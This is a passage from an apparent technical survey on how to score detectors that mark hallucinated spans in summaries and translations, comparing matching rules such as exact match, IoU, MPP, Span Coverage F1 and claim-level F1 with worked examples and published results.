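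## Pairing predicted spans with gold spans

Character counts measure how much unsupported text a detector marked. To count the errors a detector found, an evaluator has to pair each gold span with the predicted span, if any, that marks the same error. Each error then counts equally, whether it is a wrong number or an invented sentence. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the number of predicted spans, and recall is the number of pairs divided by the number of gold spans.

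The difficulty is deciding what qualifies as a pair. Published rules give detector C anything from 0 to 1.0 on the council summary.

### Rules for a match

Under exact match, a predicted span counts only if it starts and ends at the same points as a gold span. Detector B's single span matches a gold span, so B has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Neither of C's spans matches, so C scores 0, the same as a detector that marked nothing.

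Partial-overlap match gives full credit to any pair of spans that shares a minimum number of characters. If the minimum is one, both of C's spans count and C scores 1.0, while B stays at 0.67. Raising the minimum is a poor way to make the rule stricter, because the error "40" has only two characters. With a minimum of three, a detector that marked both errors perfectly would get credit for only one.

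Both rules are standard in named-entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (2025) borrows them to score detectors that mark errors in descriptions of videos. Exact match is easier to justify for names than for hallucinations, since people rarely disagree about where a name ends.

A third option is to require a minimum IoU, such as the 0.75 in *ToolHACE*. This again gives B 0.67 and C 0. A 90-character sentence can have up to 29 extra characters and still match. For the two-character span "40", one extra character lowers the IoU to 0.67, so only an exact match counts.

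The results in *ToolHACE* fit this. Some errors in the dataset are single wrong values, such as a year, and others are typically whole sentences in which a model offers to do something it has no tool for. The larger LettuceDetect model had a span F1 of 10.7% on the wrong values and 66.8% on the offers. When it was scored only on whether the response contained an error, the scores were much closer, at 42.1% and 58.1%. LettuceDetect learned its span boundaries from RAGTruth, and a similar model trained on the dataset's own spans scored 59.3% and 70.9%.

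A threshold can also be very lenient, depending on how overlap is measured. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, divide the number of shared characters by the length of the shorter span and require a result of at least 0.8. Any span wholly inside another passes, so both of C's spans match. A single span covering the entire summary would also match one of the errors.

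| Rule | A | B | C | Whole summary as one span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| IoU above 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shared ÷ shorter span, at least 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| One shared character | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| MPP | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

Papers use "span-level F1" for several of these scores and for character-level F1, so two figures with that label may not be comparable.

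### How MPP works

The first four rules in the table give each pair full credit or none, while MPP gives credit in proportion to the pair's overlap. The calculation for detector C has four steps.

1. Pair the spans one to one. "40 schools" goes with "40", and "thousands of families" with "affecting thousands of families".
2. Calculate precision and recall for each pair. "40 schools" shares 2 of its 10 characters with the gold span and covers all of it, so its precision is 0.20 and its recall 1.00. For the other pair, precision is 1.00 and recall is 21/31, or 0.68.
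3. Average over spans. Precision is the sum of the pairs' precisions divided by the number of predicted spans, (0.20 + 1.00) ÷ 2 = 0.60. Recall is the sum of their recalls divided by the number of gold spans, (1.00 + 0.68) ÷ 2 = 0.84.
4. Take the harmonic mean, which is 0.70.

An unpaired span adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the denominator, so B, which missed one of the two errors ("40"), has a recall of 0.5. By character, B scored 0.97 and C 0.72. MPP hardly changes C's score but lowers B's by almost a third because of the missed error.

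C's lead over B is small. If C had marked "40 schools by June", the eight additional characters would lower its score by only 0.03, but that would nearly erase the lead. For a two-character span, the first extra word causes most of the drop in score.

If a summary has one gold span and the detector predicts one span that overlaps it, MPP and character-level F1 are identical. Hallucinated summaries in RAGTruth average 1.2 gold spans, so the two scores will often agree on a single summary. They differ more over a whole test set. To micro-average MPP, Perrella and colleagues average the precisions over every predicted span in the test set and the recalls over every gold span, which keeps long errors from dominating the score.

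Equal weights also increase the penalty for boundary mistakes on short errors. Suppose a detector found every error in RAGTruth and added one word to each. The average gold span is 9.4 words long, so precision over the pooled words would be about 0.90. MPP precision calculated by word would be between 0.74 and 0.88, because half of the errors are five words or shorter and a one-word error with one extra word scores only 0.5.

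### Split and merged spans

A predicted span can overlap several gold spans, and several predictions can overlap one gold span. Perrella and colleagues allow each span at most one partner and choose the set of pairs that gives the highest F1. A simpler, greedy method pairs the two spans that overlap best, then repeats this with the remaining spans. It can produce fewer pairs, because an early match may use the only gold span that another prediction overlaps.

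In 2023, CH-Wang and colleagues used a partial-credit score that doesn't pair spans. For each gold span, they calculate the share of its tokens that lie in any predicted span, and recall is the average of these shares. Precision is the same calculation with gold and predicted spans swapped. Their reasons were much like those behind MPP. Counting tokens would have given long spans more weight, and exact match seemed too severe given that their own annotators disagreed about boundaries.

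If we count characters instead of tokens, their score for detector C is also 0.70. The two scores are the same whenever each span overlaps at most one span on the other side, and they differ when a detector merges or splits errors. The WMT competitions of 2019 and 2020 used a score that falls between them. It matched each span with the span on the other side that shared the most characters with it, but several spans could be matched to the same one.

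The next table shows these scores for two sets of marks on the council summary. One set is a single span from "40" to "families", which merges both errors. The other has exact boundaries for "40" but splits the second error into "affecting" and "thousands of families".

| Score | Merged | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Character-level F1 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| WMT 2019 and 2020 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
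| MPP | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The lower MPP score for the merged span is reasonable, since the detector reported one error instead of two and marked a correct deadline as hallucinated. The penalty for the split is harder to accept, because that detector marked every hallucinated word and no others, yet it loses a quarter of the score for reporting three errors instead of two.

Token classifiers such as LettuceDetect are especially likely to lose points this way. If a classifier misses only the "of" in "thousands of local families", the two remaining spans have a character-level F1 of 0.92 but an MPP score of 0.51. Researchers could join neighbouring spans before scoring, but they should report doing so, because it could easily decide a close comparison.

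The matching rule can also allow for splits and merges. Belikova and Rykov compare six scores, one of which uses such a rule. The rule first matches spans one to one, then one span to several, then several to one.

### Lengthening every span

Perrella and colleagues tested the matching rules by deliberately making the detectors' output worse. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and gpt-oss 120B to mark errors in WMT translations from 2022 to 2024, then extended both ends of every span by more and more characters. The longer spans mark the same errors less precisely, so a sound metric should give them lower scores.

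Exact-match F1 dropped to nearly zero after a few characters, MPP fell gradually, and one-character partial-overlap F1 rose. Perrella and colleagues conclude that partial overlap is unsuitable for translation because a detector can raise its score by returning needlessly long spans, and the measure also favours detectors that mark long spans for other reasons.

In the council summary, for example, a detector that marked only "by June" would overlap neither error and score 0. If its span were three characters longer at each end, it would include the first letter of "affecting". Partial-overlap matching would then count the span as a correct detection and give the detector an F1 of 0.67, the same as detector B, but its MPP score would be 0.03.

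There seems to be no published lengthening test on summaries, but some arithmetic suggests that partial overlap would do badly there too. Suppose a detector correctly identified which RAGTruth summaries contained an error but could not locate the errors, so it marked each of those summaries in full. Every predicted span would overlap an error, so precision would be 1. With 1.2 gold spans per hallucinated summary, recall would be about 0.83 and F1 about 0.91. MPP would be around 0.2, because about 13% of the marked text is hallucinated.

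In Huang and Lane's test, the share of gold spans that GPT-5-mini's predictions overlapped has the same weakness, because it is partial-overlap recall without the requirement that spans be paired one to one.

*Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of language models that evaluate translations, still accepts partial overlap. It keeps the one-character rule as its main score despite the lengthening test, because it gives more weight to whether a model and a human identified the same error than to how well their boundaries agree. It uses MPP only as a secondary check.

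This is a reasonable aim, and MPP does mix the two questions. A score of 0.5 could mean that a detector found every error with poor boundaries or half of them with perfect ones. One-to-one pairing also limits how much a detector can gain by marking everything in many small pieces, since each extra piece lowers precision. In *Beyond Prompts*, DeepSeek-V3.2 marked about 12 non-trivial spans per passage where a human marked 5.3, and its precision on the more severe errors was only 15% to 17%, depending on the measure. But the rule doesn't similarly limit what a detector can gain by marking long spans, so it is safest when the detectors mark spans of similar length, which an evaluator can easily check and report.

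A language model can also judge whether two spans refer to the same error, even if their boundaries differ. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) compares this approach with a fixed matching rule. The two were positively correlated on every metric, and the results changed little when a second model did the judging. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the two methods could still rank detectors differently and the two models may share a bias.

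### Rankings that depend on the rule

Perrella and colleagues scored 13 programs on WMT's 2025 translations, and the programs' ranking varies considerably with the matching rule. The table gives the ranks of five programs under micro-averaging. The last column is the competition's own score, which counts characters.

| Program | Exact match | One shared character | MPP | WMT 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
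| Qwen3 235B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 11 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| AIP, secondary entry | 1 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| xCOMET-XL | 12 | 6 | 8 | 3 |

AIP's secondary entry ranks first under exact match and twelfth under the competition's score. xCOMET-XXL rises from eleventh under exact match to third under partial overlap. A more likely reason than long spans is that many of its spans overlap an error but begin or end in a different place from the annotators' spans. Long spans are probably not the reason because, on a different set of translations, Thellmann and colleagues found that xCOMET-XXL marked more and shorter spans than the language models they tested.

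Ranks make some of these differences look larger than they are. Under MPP, xCOMET-XXL has an F1 of 18.3 out of 100 and AIP's entry 18.2, and only 2.5 points separate third place from ninth. Precision and recall are more useful than their ranks for choosing between these two programs. AIP's entry has a precision of 37.3 and a recall of 12.0, while xCOMET-XXL has a precision of 16.4 and a recall of 21.4.

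A similar reordering occurs in a task closer to summarisation. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert unsupported claims into peer reviews of scientific papers. Detectors then had to find those claims by checking each review against its paper.

| Detector | Exact match | Partial overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 0.41 | 0.52 |
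| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Among the seven prompted models that Lin and colleagues tested, Qwen3-32B ranks sixth under exact match and third under partial overlap. The gap between the two scores is 0.11 to 0.20 for the prompted models and at most 0.04 for the three fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models were trained on reviews produced by the same editing process as the test reviews, so they had seen many examples of where an inserted error begins and ends. Human annotators, who marked the spans in RAGTruth, are less consistent about boundaries, so exact match would probably penalize a fine-tuned detector more on that dataset.

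Thellmann and colleagues measured how much exact match lowers scores by rejecting near misses. On 1,407 translations, each containing one planted error, they compared exact match with a rule that accepts up to three extra tokens on each side of the gold span. For errors of meaning, the looser rule raised F1 from 0.21 to 0.48 for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.34 to 0.60 for Mistral-Large and from 0.10 to 0.31 for LLaMA-4, and the models' ranking stayed the same. Any looser rule raises scores, but a predicted span that contains the whole error and only a few other words is unlikely to match by chance.

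That rule allows a predicted span to have extra words but not missing ones. Detector C would score 0.5, because it would get credit for "40 schools" but not for "thousands of families", which leaves out "affecting".

### Widening spans to gain points

Researchers adjust their spans to suit the score. AlexandriaX-2026, a competition on translation into Arabic dialects, ranked error detectors by the average of a character-level F1 and an F1 for the category of each error. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (Alamr, Altuwaijri and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, in which GPT-5.5 proposed the errors and a much smaller model, trained on the competition's annotations, widened the spans. The team widened them because half of the score depended on which characters were marked, and a language model tends to mark only the word it identifies as wrong.

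Afterwards, they rescored the stages of the system with micro-averaged MPP.

| Data | Change to the spans | Official score | MPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,263 texts, cross-validation | Widening | +0.0090 | +0.0019 |
| 1,263 texts, cross-validation | Joining fragments | +0.0069 | +0.0095 |
| 138 development texts | Widening | +0.0059 | −0.0014 |
| 138 development texts | Adding spans that two models agreed on | +0.0163 | +0.0199 |
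| 138 development texts | Joining fragments | +0.0035 | +0.0014 |

Widening spans raised the official score almost five times as much as it raised MPP. Alamr and colleagues attribute this to the extra characters, which cover more of the gold text but lower the precision of each pair. In one translation, GPT-5.5 had marked exactly the right word, and widening added six characters, which cut the character-level F1 from 1.0 to 0.57. Adding spans raised both scores. Joining fragments raised MPP more than the official score in cross-validation, as we would expect, since MPP penalizes splits, but less on the small development set.

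MPP ignores categories and the official score does not, so the two are not fully comparable. On the competition's hidden test set, widening raised the official score by 0.0095, mostly through the category half, which rose by 0.0152 while the character-level half rose by 0.0038. The same may be true of the cross-validation results, so they are weak evidence of how much character counting alone rewards wider spans.

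The score can reward crude predictions. On the development set, marking each entire translation as one error of the most common category scored 0.369, well above the organisers' baseline of 0.261, though its exact-match F1 was 0.047.

### MPP at WMT 2026 and its remaining limits

WMT (2026) made micro-averaged MPP the main score for its 2026 competition on marking translation errors and added weights for severity. A major error counts 1 and a minor one 0.25, in both precision and recall. A pair scores lower if the detector and the annotators disagree about severity. The organisers planned to search for the best one-to-one pairing and to use greedy matching only if the search took too long.

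The weights could change scores on summaries a lot. Suppose the annotators of the council summary had rated the wrong number as major and the claim about families as minor, and the detectors had given the same ratings. B's score would fall from 0.67 to 0.33 and C's from 0.70 to 0.52, so C would be clearly ahead. RAGTruth's labels for evident and subtle hallucinations would be a doubtful substitute for severity ratings, because a subtle error can be as harmful as an evident one.

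MPP also has a weakness that the lengthening test doesn't cover. It counts false alarms without regard to their length, so a detector can improve its score by combining them. Suppose detector C also makes three false alarms in a clean summary. With five predicted spans, its precision over the two summaries is 0.24 and its F1 is 0.37. If it replaces the three false alarms with one long span covering them all, precision rises to 0.40 and F1 to 0.54, even though it now marks more correct text as hallucinated. The other scores that count pairs share this problem. Reporting character-level precision beside the MPP score would expose it.

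Finally, MPP still treats the annotators' boundaries as correct. A detector that marks only "20 and 32" in RAGTruth's ultrasound error scores no better under MPP than under character-level scoring. Partial credit is better than the zero that exact match would give, but it treats a shorter, defensible span as mostly wrong.

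## Scores that accept more than one correct boundary

Exact match, character-level F1 and MPP all treat the span the annotators marked as the only correct extent of an error. A detector that marks only "20 and 32" in RAGTruth's ultrasound error therefore loses most of the credit.

Researchers have tried four ways around this assumption: accepting any span inside the gold span, keeping every annotator's marks without merging them, asking a language model whether two marks refer to the same error, and judging separate claims while ignoring the marked text. Each makes its own assumption, which a detector can exploit.

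### Accepting any span inside the gold span

Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1, which counts a predicted span as correct only if it lies wholly inside a gold span:

precision = predicted spans that lie inside a gold span ÷ all predicted spans

recall = gold spans that contain a predicted span ÷ all gold spans

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the council example, detector B's only span matches a gold span exactly, so its precision is 1, its recall 0.5 and its F1 0.67. Detector C gets full credit for "thousands of families", although it left out "affecting". Its other span, "40 schools", gets no credit because it extends past "40", so C's precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. Detector A marked only "40 schools" and scores 0.

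The tolerance covers detector spans that are shorter than the annotators' spans, but not longer ones. A detector that marks "20 and 32" in the ultrasound error now scores 1.0. If the annotators had marked "20 and 32" and the detector the longer phrase, it would score 0. In Huang and Lane's test, every GPT-5-mini span that extended past the annotators' marks would also score 0.

The score therefore assumes that a gold span is a region containing the error, and that a narrower mark is a more specific answer. This assumption is reasonable if annotators mark whole claims. If they had marked "It will close 40 schools by June" in the council summary, C would score 1.0. The assumption is poor if they mark the smallest wrong phrase, because almost no other span fits inside "40". RAGTruth has gold spans of both kinds.

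Belikova and Rykov tried the score on the 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM, treating one annotator's marks as the prediction. The reference was either the text that most of the other annotators had marked or the union of all their marks. They also scored the cases where the prediction lay strictly inside the union, and an artificial prediction that marked one character per gold span.

| Score | Majority | Union | Prediction inside union | One character per gold span |
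|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Character-level F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.057 |
| IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.503 | 0.031 |
| DetEval | 0.574 | 0.239 | 0.281 | 0.014 |
| CLEval | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.605 | 0.057 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

DetEval and CLEval come from research on finding text in images. To match one prediction to one gold span, DetEval requires the prediction to cover at least 80% of the gold span, but only 40% of the prediction has to lie inside it. DetEval is therefore stricter about missing text than extra text, while Span Coverage F1 is stricter about extra text. CLEval counts characters and subtracts one for each surplus span when a detector splits or merges errors, so it stays close to character-level F1.

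When the reference grew from the majority to the union, Span Coverage F1 rose from 0.410 to 0.750 and character-level F1 fell from 0.653 to 0.568. Much of the rise follows from the score's definition. Any span inside the majority's marks is also inside the union, so precision cannot fall. The score of 1.000 for predictions inside the union also follows from the definition, as Belikova and Rykov say. The experiment confirms that the score behaves as designed, but it only scored annotators against one another, so we don't know how the score would rank detectors.

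The Span Coverage F1 of 0.410 is the more surprising figure. It is well below character-level F1 when both are measured against the majority's marks, because an annotator who marked one word more than the majority got no credit for that span. Span Coverage F1 is therefore not the more lenient score.

Shrinking a detector's spans can inflate its score. The one-character predictions covered 3.1% of the reference text on average and still scored 1.000, although their IoU was 0.031. No real detector could make those predictions, because Belikova and Rykov placed them inside the gold spans. But a detector could keep only the first word of each span it finds. That would leave C with "40" and "thousands" and raise its score from 0.50 to 1.0. Shortening the first span to "40" is an improvement, but with the second shortened to "thousands", an editor would no longer see that the whole clause is unsupported.

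A detector can also raise its score by splitting spans, because several predictions can count as correct inside the same gold span. If C marked "thousands", "of" and "families" separately, three of its four spans would be correct instead of one of two, and its F1 would rise to 0.60. The one-to-one pairing in MPP prevents this.

Belikova and Rykov advise reporting an overlap score, such as character-level F1 or IoU, alongside Span Coverage F1. A detector with high coverage and low IoU marks only fragments. One with low coverage and high IoU finds the right passages but marks too much. Neither score shows whether a detector splits one span into several, so it makes sense to also report the number of predicted spans.

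### Keeping every annotator's marks

Span Coverage F1 still needs a set of gold spans, so someone has to merge the annotators' marks. One of the two scores in Mu-SHROOM avoids this step (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025, *SemEval-2025 Task 3*). At least three people annotated each answer, with instructions to mark the fewest characters that would have to change to make the answer correct.

The competition's main score was IoU against the characters that a majority of annotators had marked. Because the organisers doubted there was a single correct answer, they added a second score based on the share of annotators who marked each character. The detector gives a probability for each character, and the score is Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) between these probabilities and the annotators' shares. It is 1 if both put the characters in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

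Suppose three people marked the wrong number in the council summary's "It will close 40 schools by June" as "close 40", "40 schools" and "close 40 schools by June". All three included "40", two included "close", two included "schools", one included "by June", and nobody included "It will". The table scores four possible outputs on these 32 characters.

| Detector's output | IoU with the majority | ρ |
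|---|---|---|
| Marks "40" | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Marks "close 40 schools" | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Probabilities equal to the annotators' shares | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probabilities one tenth as high | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The second output has a ρ below 1 because yes-or-no marks cannot show that "40" is more certain than "schools". The last output has a ρ of 1 because only the order of the probabilities matters, but none of them exceeds 0.1, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would mark nothing. Vázquez and colleagues describe ρ as a measure of calibration to humans. That overstates what ρ measures, since a calibrated detector would need the right probabilities as well as the right order.

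Both kinds of mismatch occurred among the 43 teams. HausaNLP's English entry had a ρ of 0.42 and an IoU of 0.03. ATLANTIS won in Spanish with an IoU of 0.53, but its ρ was 0.01. Marks that match the majority this closely would normally correlate with the shares too, so the team probably submitted separate probabilities that carried little information. The low ρ didn't affect its rank, because the organisers used ρ only to break ties.

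Prompted language models usually write out spans without probabilities, which puts them at a disadvantage. When a team submitted only marks, the organisers converted them to probabilities of 0 and 1. Prompt-based entries did about as well as the others on IoU but slightly worse on ρ. One team, SmurfCat, sampled its model's answer repeatedly to obtain probabilities.

There is some evidence that ρ works as intended. IoU tended to be lower on answers where the annotators disagreed. This relationship was weaker for ρ in 12 of the 14 languages and equally strong in the other two. In Chinese, the correlation between annotator agreement and score was 0.37 for IoU and 0.04 for ρ.

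The score assumes that the share of annotators who marked a word indicates how doubtful the word is. But a share of one third can also mean that everyone saw the same error and one person drew a wider boundary. In the example, none of the three annotators may have thought June was wrong, yet a detector scores better if it gives "by June" a higher probability than "It will".

A detector could improve its ρ without checking any facts by learning which words people tend to mark. Mu-SHROOM's annotators were told to concentrate on content words, so giving names and numbers higher probabilities than words like "of" should raise ρ on many answers.

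A detector can raise its score more easily on clean texts, where nobody marked anything. ρ is undefined for these texts, so Mu-SHROOM sets it to 1 if the detector gave every part of the text the same probability and to 0 otherwise. This rule had little effect in the competition because only a handful of answers were clean. It would decide the result on RAGTruth's test summaries, most of which are clean. A detector that gave every character a probability of 0 would average 0.773, as it would under macro-averaged F1. A token classifier that ranked the characters perfectly in every hallucinated summary, but whose probabilities varied slightly within each clean one, would average 0.227.

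In any case, nobody can compute ρ on RAGTruth without new annotation, because the two annotators' separate marks are not public.

### Asking a language model whether two marks match

Two people can mark entirely different words for the same error, such as "20 and 32" and "the best" in the ultrasound example. Span Coverage F1 is 0 when such marks are compared, as are the overlap scores. A reader would see that both marks concern the same mistake, and a language model may detect this too.

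*Beyond Prompts* tried this on translations from English to Russian. GPT-5.4 paired the annotators' spans with the detector's spans that described the same error, whatever their boundaries. Each pair earned full credit. The table compares the resulting F1 scores with those from two other rules, for a human expert and two language models that received the same prompt. The human's MPP score is calculated from the published changes in precision and recall.

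| Annotator or detector | One shared character | MPP | GPT-5.4's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 45.5 | about 40 | 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.3 | 36.8 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.9 | 39.6 | 51.7 |

Each of the three ranks first under one of the rules, although Gemini and the human are almost level under MPP. The models drop under MPP because they mark more text around each error. Moving from the one-character rule to MPP lowered the precision of the single-model detectors by 14 to 20 points and that of the human by only about 6.

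A system that merges the findings of three models beat the human under both the one-character rule (52.1) and GPT-5.4's pairing (56.4). *Beyond Prompts* concludes that its detectors are strong under all three rules, but that the rule affects their exact order and whether they beat a human. That seems right, so a claim of human-level performance should name the matching rule.

GPT-5.4 was also one of the models under test, so it may have been biased towards marks it would have made itself. No person checked its pairs, and *Beyond Prompts* uses them only as supplementary evidence.

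*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) replaces marked spans in summaries with short written descriptions of each error. In one example, a summary says that Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were both 39, while the source says that Armstrong was 38. An annotator could reasonably mark "both", "39" or Armstrong's name, but the error is easy to describe.

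GPT-4o matched the detectors' descriptions with the annotators'. Compared with human matches for 140 summaries, GPT-4o's had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92. This is accurate enough to compare detectors whose scores differ clearly, but these figures don't show whether GPT-4o's mistakes favour particular models.

GPT-4o, one of the detectors tested, also helped with the annotation. It suggested errors that the original annotators had missed, and after people checked the suggestions, the number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. This may have given GPT-4o an advantage, but its best F1 was 0.59, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.67.

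The choice of judge can shift scores noticeably. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, models had to find planted errors in factual passages. Their average precision was 0.352 under one judge model and 0.309 under another. A fixed rule that accepted any overlap gave an average F1 of 44.4%, compared with 36.8% under the first judge.

The models ranked in nearly the same order under the fixed rule and the judge (rank correlation 0.95). But their F1 scores ranged from 17% to 73%, and with differences that large, almost any sensible rule would produce a similar order. Anyone who publishes a score from the judge should name its exact version, since companies update and withdraw their models.

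Matching by language model assumes that two marks either describe the same error or do not, and that the judge can tell which. Vague output may have no definite match, so it can receive credit it does not deserve. If a detector marked the whole second sentence of the council summary, a generous judge could match the mark to either error. A description such as "the figures do not agree with the source" would fit many errors.

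Peisakhovsky and colleagues note that models may also list the same issue more than once. If every repeat could count as a match, a detector with two correct findings and two false ones would raise its precision from 0.50 to 0.67 by listing each correct finding twice. One-to-one pairing removes that gain. Reporting how much text each detector marks would reveal overly wide spans.

Written descriptions have a further cost, because they shut out detectors such as LettuceDetect, which mark words without giving a reason.

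### Scoring claims instead of spans

The boundary problem disappears if the unit is a claim. Someone splits the summary into short statements that can be true or false separately, annotators label each one as supported or unsupported, and the evaluator computes F1 over the unsupported claims. The council summary might yield five:

1. The council approved the budget.
2. The approval came on Tuesday.
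3. 40 schools will close.
4. The closures will happen by June.
5. The closures will affect thousands of families.

The third and fifth claims are unsupported. If a mark on the wrong words counts as flagging the claim, detectors A and B each find one of the two and score 0.67. C finds both and scores 1.0, because including "schools" and leaving out "affecting" no longer lowers its score.

The result now depends on how the summary is split into claims. Evaluators often word claims so that each makes sense alone, so the fourth claim could become "40 schools will close by June". That repeats the wrong number, making three claims unsupported. Although the summary and the marks haven't changed, A's F1 rises to 0.80 because its mark catches two of the three, while B's drops to 0.50 because it catches only one.

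Peisakhovsky and colleagues had models split summaries into claims before checking them, which could produce duplicate reports of the same error. In their example, a summary says "The government presented new measures to stabilize prices", but the central bank had introduced the measures. The government appears in two of the three claims split from this sentence, so a model that checks each claim reports the error twice. They added a step in which the model merges duplicates.

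It is also unclear how small a claim should be. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) endorses the view that neither very small nor very large claims are ideal, because the smallest facts lose the context needed to check them. Large claims have the same weakness as sentence labels. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a statement with several parts was not split, the model tended to accept it even when the evidence supported only some of those parts.

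The instructions for splitting text into statements also determine what can count as an error. *TriQua* (2026) asks for statements that an outside fact-checker could in principle verify, so pure opinion is never scored. An annotator marking spans might well have flagged an opinion that the source did not express.

Basing the split on grammar can make it less arbitrary. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (2024) divides summaries and other texts into questions and answers about who did what. Peisakhovsky and colleagues object that a single answer can still contain several facts. "Following Amazon's record number of sales", for example, names a company, a time and a record.

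Another approach is to score the split itself. *DecMetrics* (2025) includes a completeness measure, in which a model estimates whether the claims together cover everything in the original. This should catch a split that drops the families from the council summary, but it makes the evaluation depend on one more model.

Belikova and Rykov warn that claim-level scores are not interchangeable when they come from different ways of splitting a summary into claims, because the split determines how many claims there are to find. If each detector makes its own split, its score reflects both how well it splits and how well it checks. They suggest converting the verdicts to sentence labels when comparing such detectors, which loses much of the detail that claims were meant to provide.

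A detector that chooses its own claims can also inflate its score. *Core* (2024) shows this problem in text-generating models scored by the share of their claims that are supported. A model writing a biography of Joe Biden could repeat "Biden is a human" ten times and get a perfect score. To prevent this, *Core* counts only claims that are informative and not repeated.

The same trick would work for a detector scored by accuracy. Detector A judges four of the five council claims correctly, for an accuracy of 0.80. If it added five trivial claims, such as "There is a council", its accuracy would rise to 0.90. F1 over unsupported claims would not reward these additions, but a detector could still raise its F1 by restating an error it had found as several claims. An evaluator can prevent both problems by fixing the list of claims before running any detector, though someone then has to decide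 whether the number of schools and the June deadline are one claim or two.
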